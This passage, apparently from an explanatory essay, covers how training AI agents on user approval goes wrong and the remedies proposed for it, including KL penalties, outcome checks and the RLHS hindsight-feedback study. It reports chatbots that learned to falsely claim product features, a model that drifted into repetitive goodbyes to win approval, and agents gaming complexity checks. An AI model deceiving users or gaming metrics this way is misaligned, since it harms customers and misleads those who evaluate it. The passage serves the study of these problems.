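One remedy is to reward other things as well as approval. Meta did this with helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI already used many reward signals. But adding a reward reduces the others' share of the total weight, even if their own weights stay the same. In Meta's aggressive version, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 out of a total of 1.3, or 54%, compared with 70% in the baseline.

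With a weighted sum, a high score for approval can also make up for a low score elsewhere. Suppose a user types something unclear. A reply that asks what she meant scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts, while a warm goodbye scores 0.6 and 0.8. With Meta's helpfulness weight of 0.7, the totals are:

| Weight on hearts | Question | Goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58 | 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50 |
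| 0.3 | 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 | 0.42 + 0.24 = 0.66 |

Han and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. With a threshold of 0.7, the goodbye would lose no matter how heavily hearts were weighted. Their own training seems to have protected helpfulness even less than a weighted sum would, because each reward had its own set of prompts, and nothing directly rewarded a helpful reply to a prompt in the hearts set.

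Another remedy is to limit how far training can change the agent. Companies often subtract a penalty from the reward for each reply:

$$\text{reward} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities that the new and original models would write that reply, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log term is called the *KL divergence*. If a reply becomes ten times as likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23.

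A KL penalty discourages all changes to a model, good and bad, and some bad changes barely increase it. Meta used one, but the share of replies containing "bye" still almost quadrupled in the aggressive version, from 0.72% to 2.8%. That increase can add as little as about 0.02 to the KL divergence, because so few replies change.

A company can also put less weight on approval. Han and colleagues preferred the moderate version, in which they saw no repetitive goodbyes. But "bye" still appeared in its output nearly three times as often as in the baseline's, so it had probably learned a milder form of the same behavior. To choose a sensible weight, a company needs some measure of quality besides the approval it is training on.

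Checking outcomes can reveal failures that satisfaction ratings miss. In the online shop that Bodhwani and colleagues simulated, checking the database revealed the missed T-shirt order regardless of how satisfied the customer was. But a check finds only the problems it covers. Since the GPT-4o update, OpenAI has said it will add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release.

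Agents can also learn to score well on outcome checks without doing better work. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to split code into needlessly small functions to get a better complexity score. A company should therefore keep some checks out of training and occasionally have people look for problems that none of the checks cover.

### Asking for feedback after the outcome

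Approval is a poor reward partly because people often give it before they know the outcome. They have to predict it, and the agent can influence their prediction. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing people a simulated outcome before asking for their feedback.

The main test used a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses from three options or buys nothing. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. With ordinary feedback, the customer judges the conversation after deciding what to buy, while with RLHS she first finds out whether her purchase has the feature.

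Liang and colleagues scored each decision separately from the customer's rating. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $900 and the customer pays $1,500 for another suitable one, the score is 0.6.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback for training. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. After training on immediate feedback, one small chatbot's ratings averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' decisions scored −0.71. At least 71% of the simulated customers must therefore have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. After training with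 hindsight, its ratings averaged only 0.41, but the decision score rose to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested a different pair of trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online, with 100 using each. Each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

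| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that compared the chatbots by asking customers at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The second ratings differed by more than one point. The decision scores are particularly useful evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion.

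The shopping task suits this method unusually well because each customer had one clear requirement, which a product either met or didn't. The participants were pretending to shop, with requirements the researchers had given them, so they were more like annotators than operators. Since a language model gave the training feedback for both chatbots, the study doesn't show how much a chatbot trained on real customers' immediate ratings would learn to mislead people.

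The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfect. When the small chatbot's own model, rather than the larger one, simulated them, the decision score fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71. Liang and colleagues explain that the chatbot gains nothing by making false claims if the simulation doesn't take those claims into account. But a consistently wrong simulation, such as one that assumed every product was reliable, would teach the agent to give bad advice.

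Hindsight also has to extend far enough. Liang and colleagues give a limit on how much the comparison between two agents could still change because of consequences after the last simulated step, $N$:

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

$r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 9 when $N$ is 0, about 1.1 when $N$ is 20, and about 0.05 when $N$ is 50. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, later consequences matter almost as much as early ones, so the simulation has to run much longer.

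A company could instead wait for real outcomes. That avoids errors in the simulation, but training takes longer and fewer people will probably respond. Waiting alone is not enough, because a developer may still not know a month later that her login page has a security flaw. The company would have to test the page and show her the result before asking for a rating.
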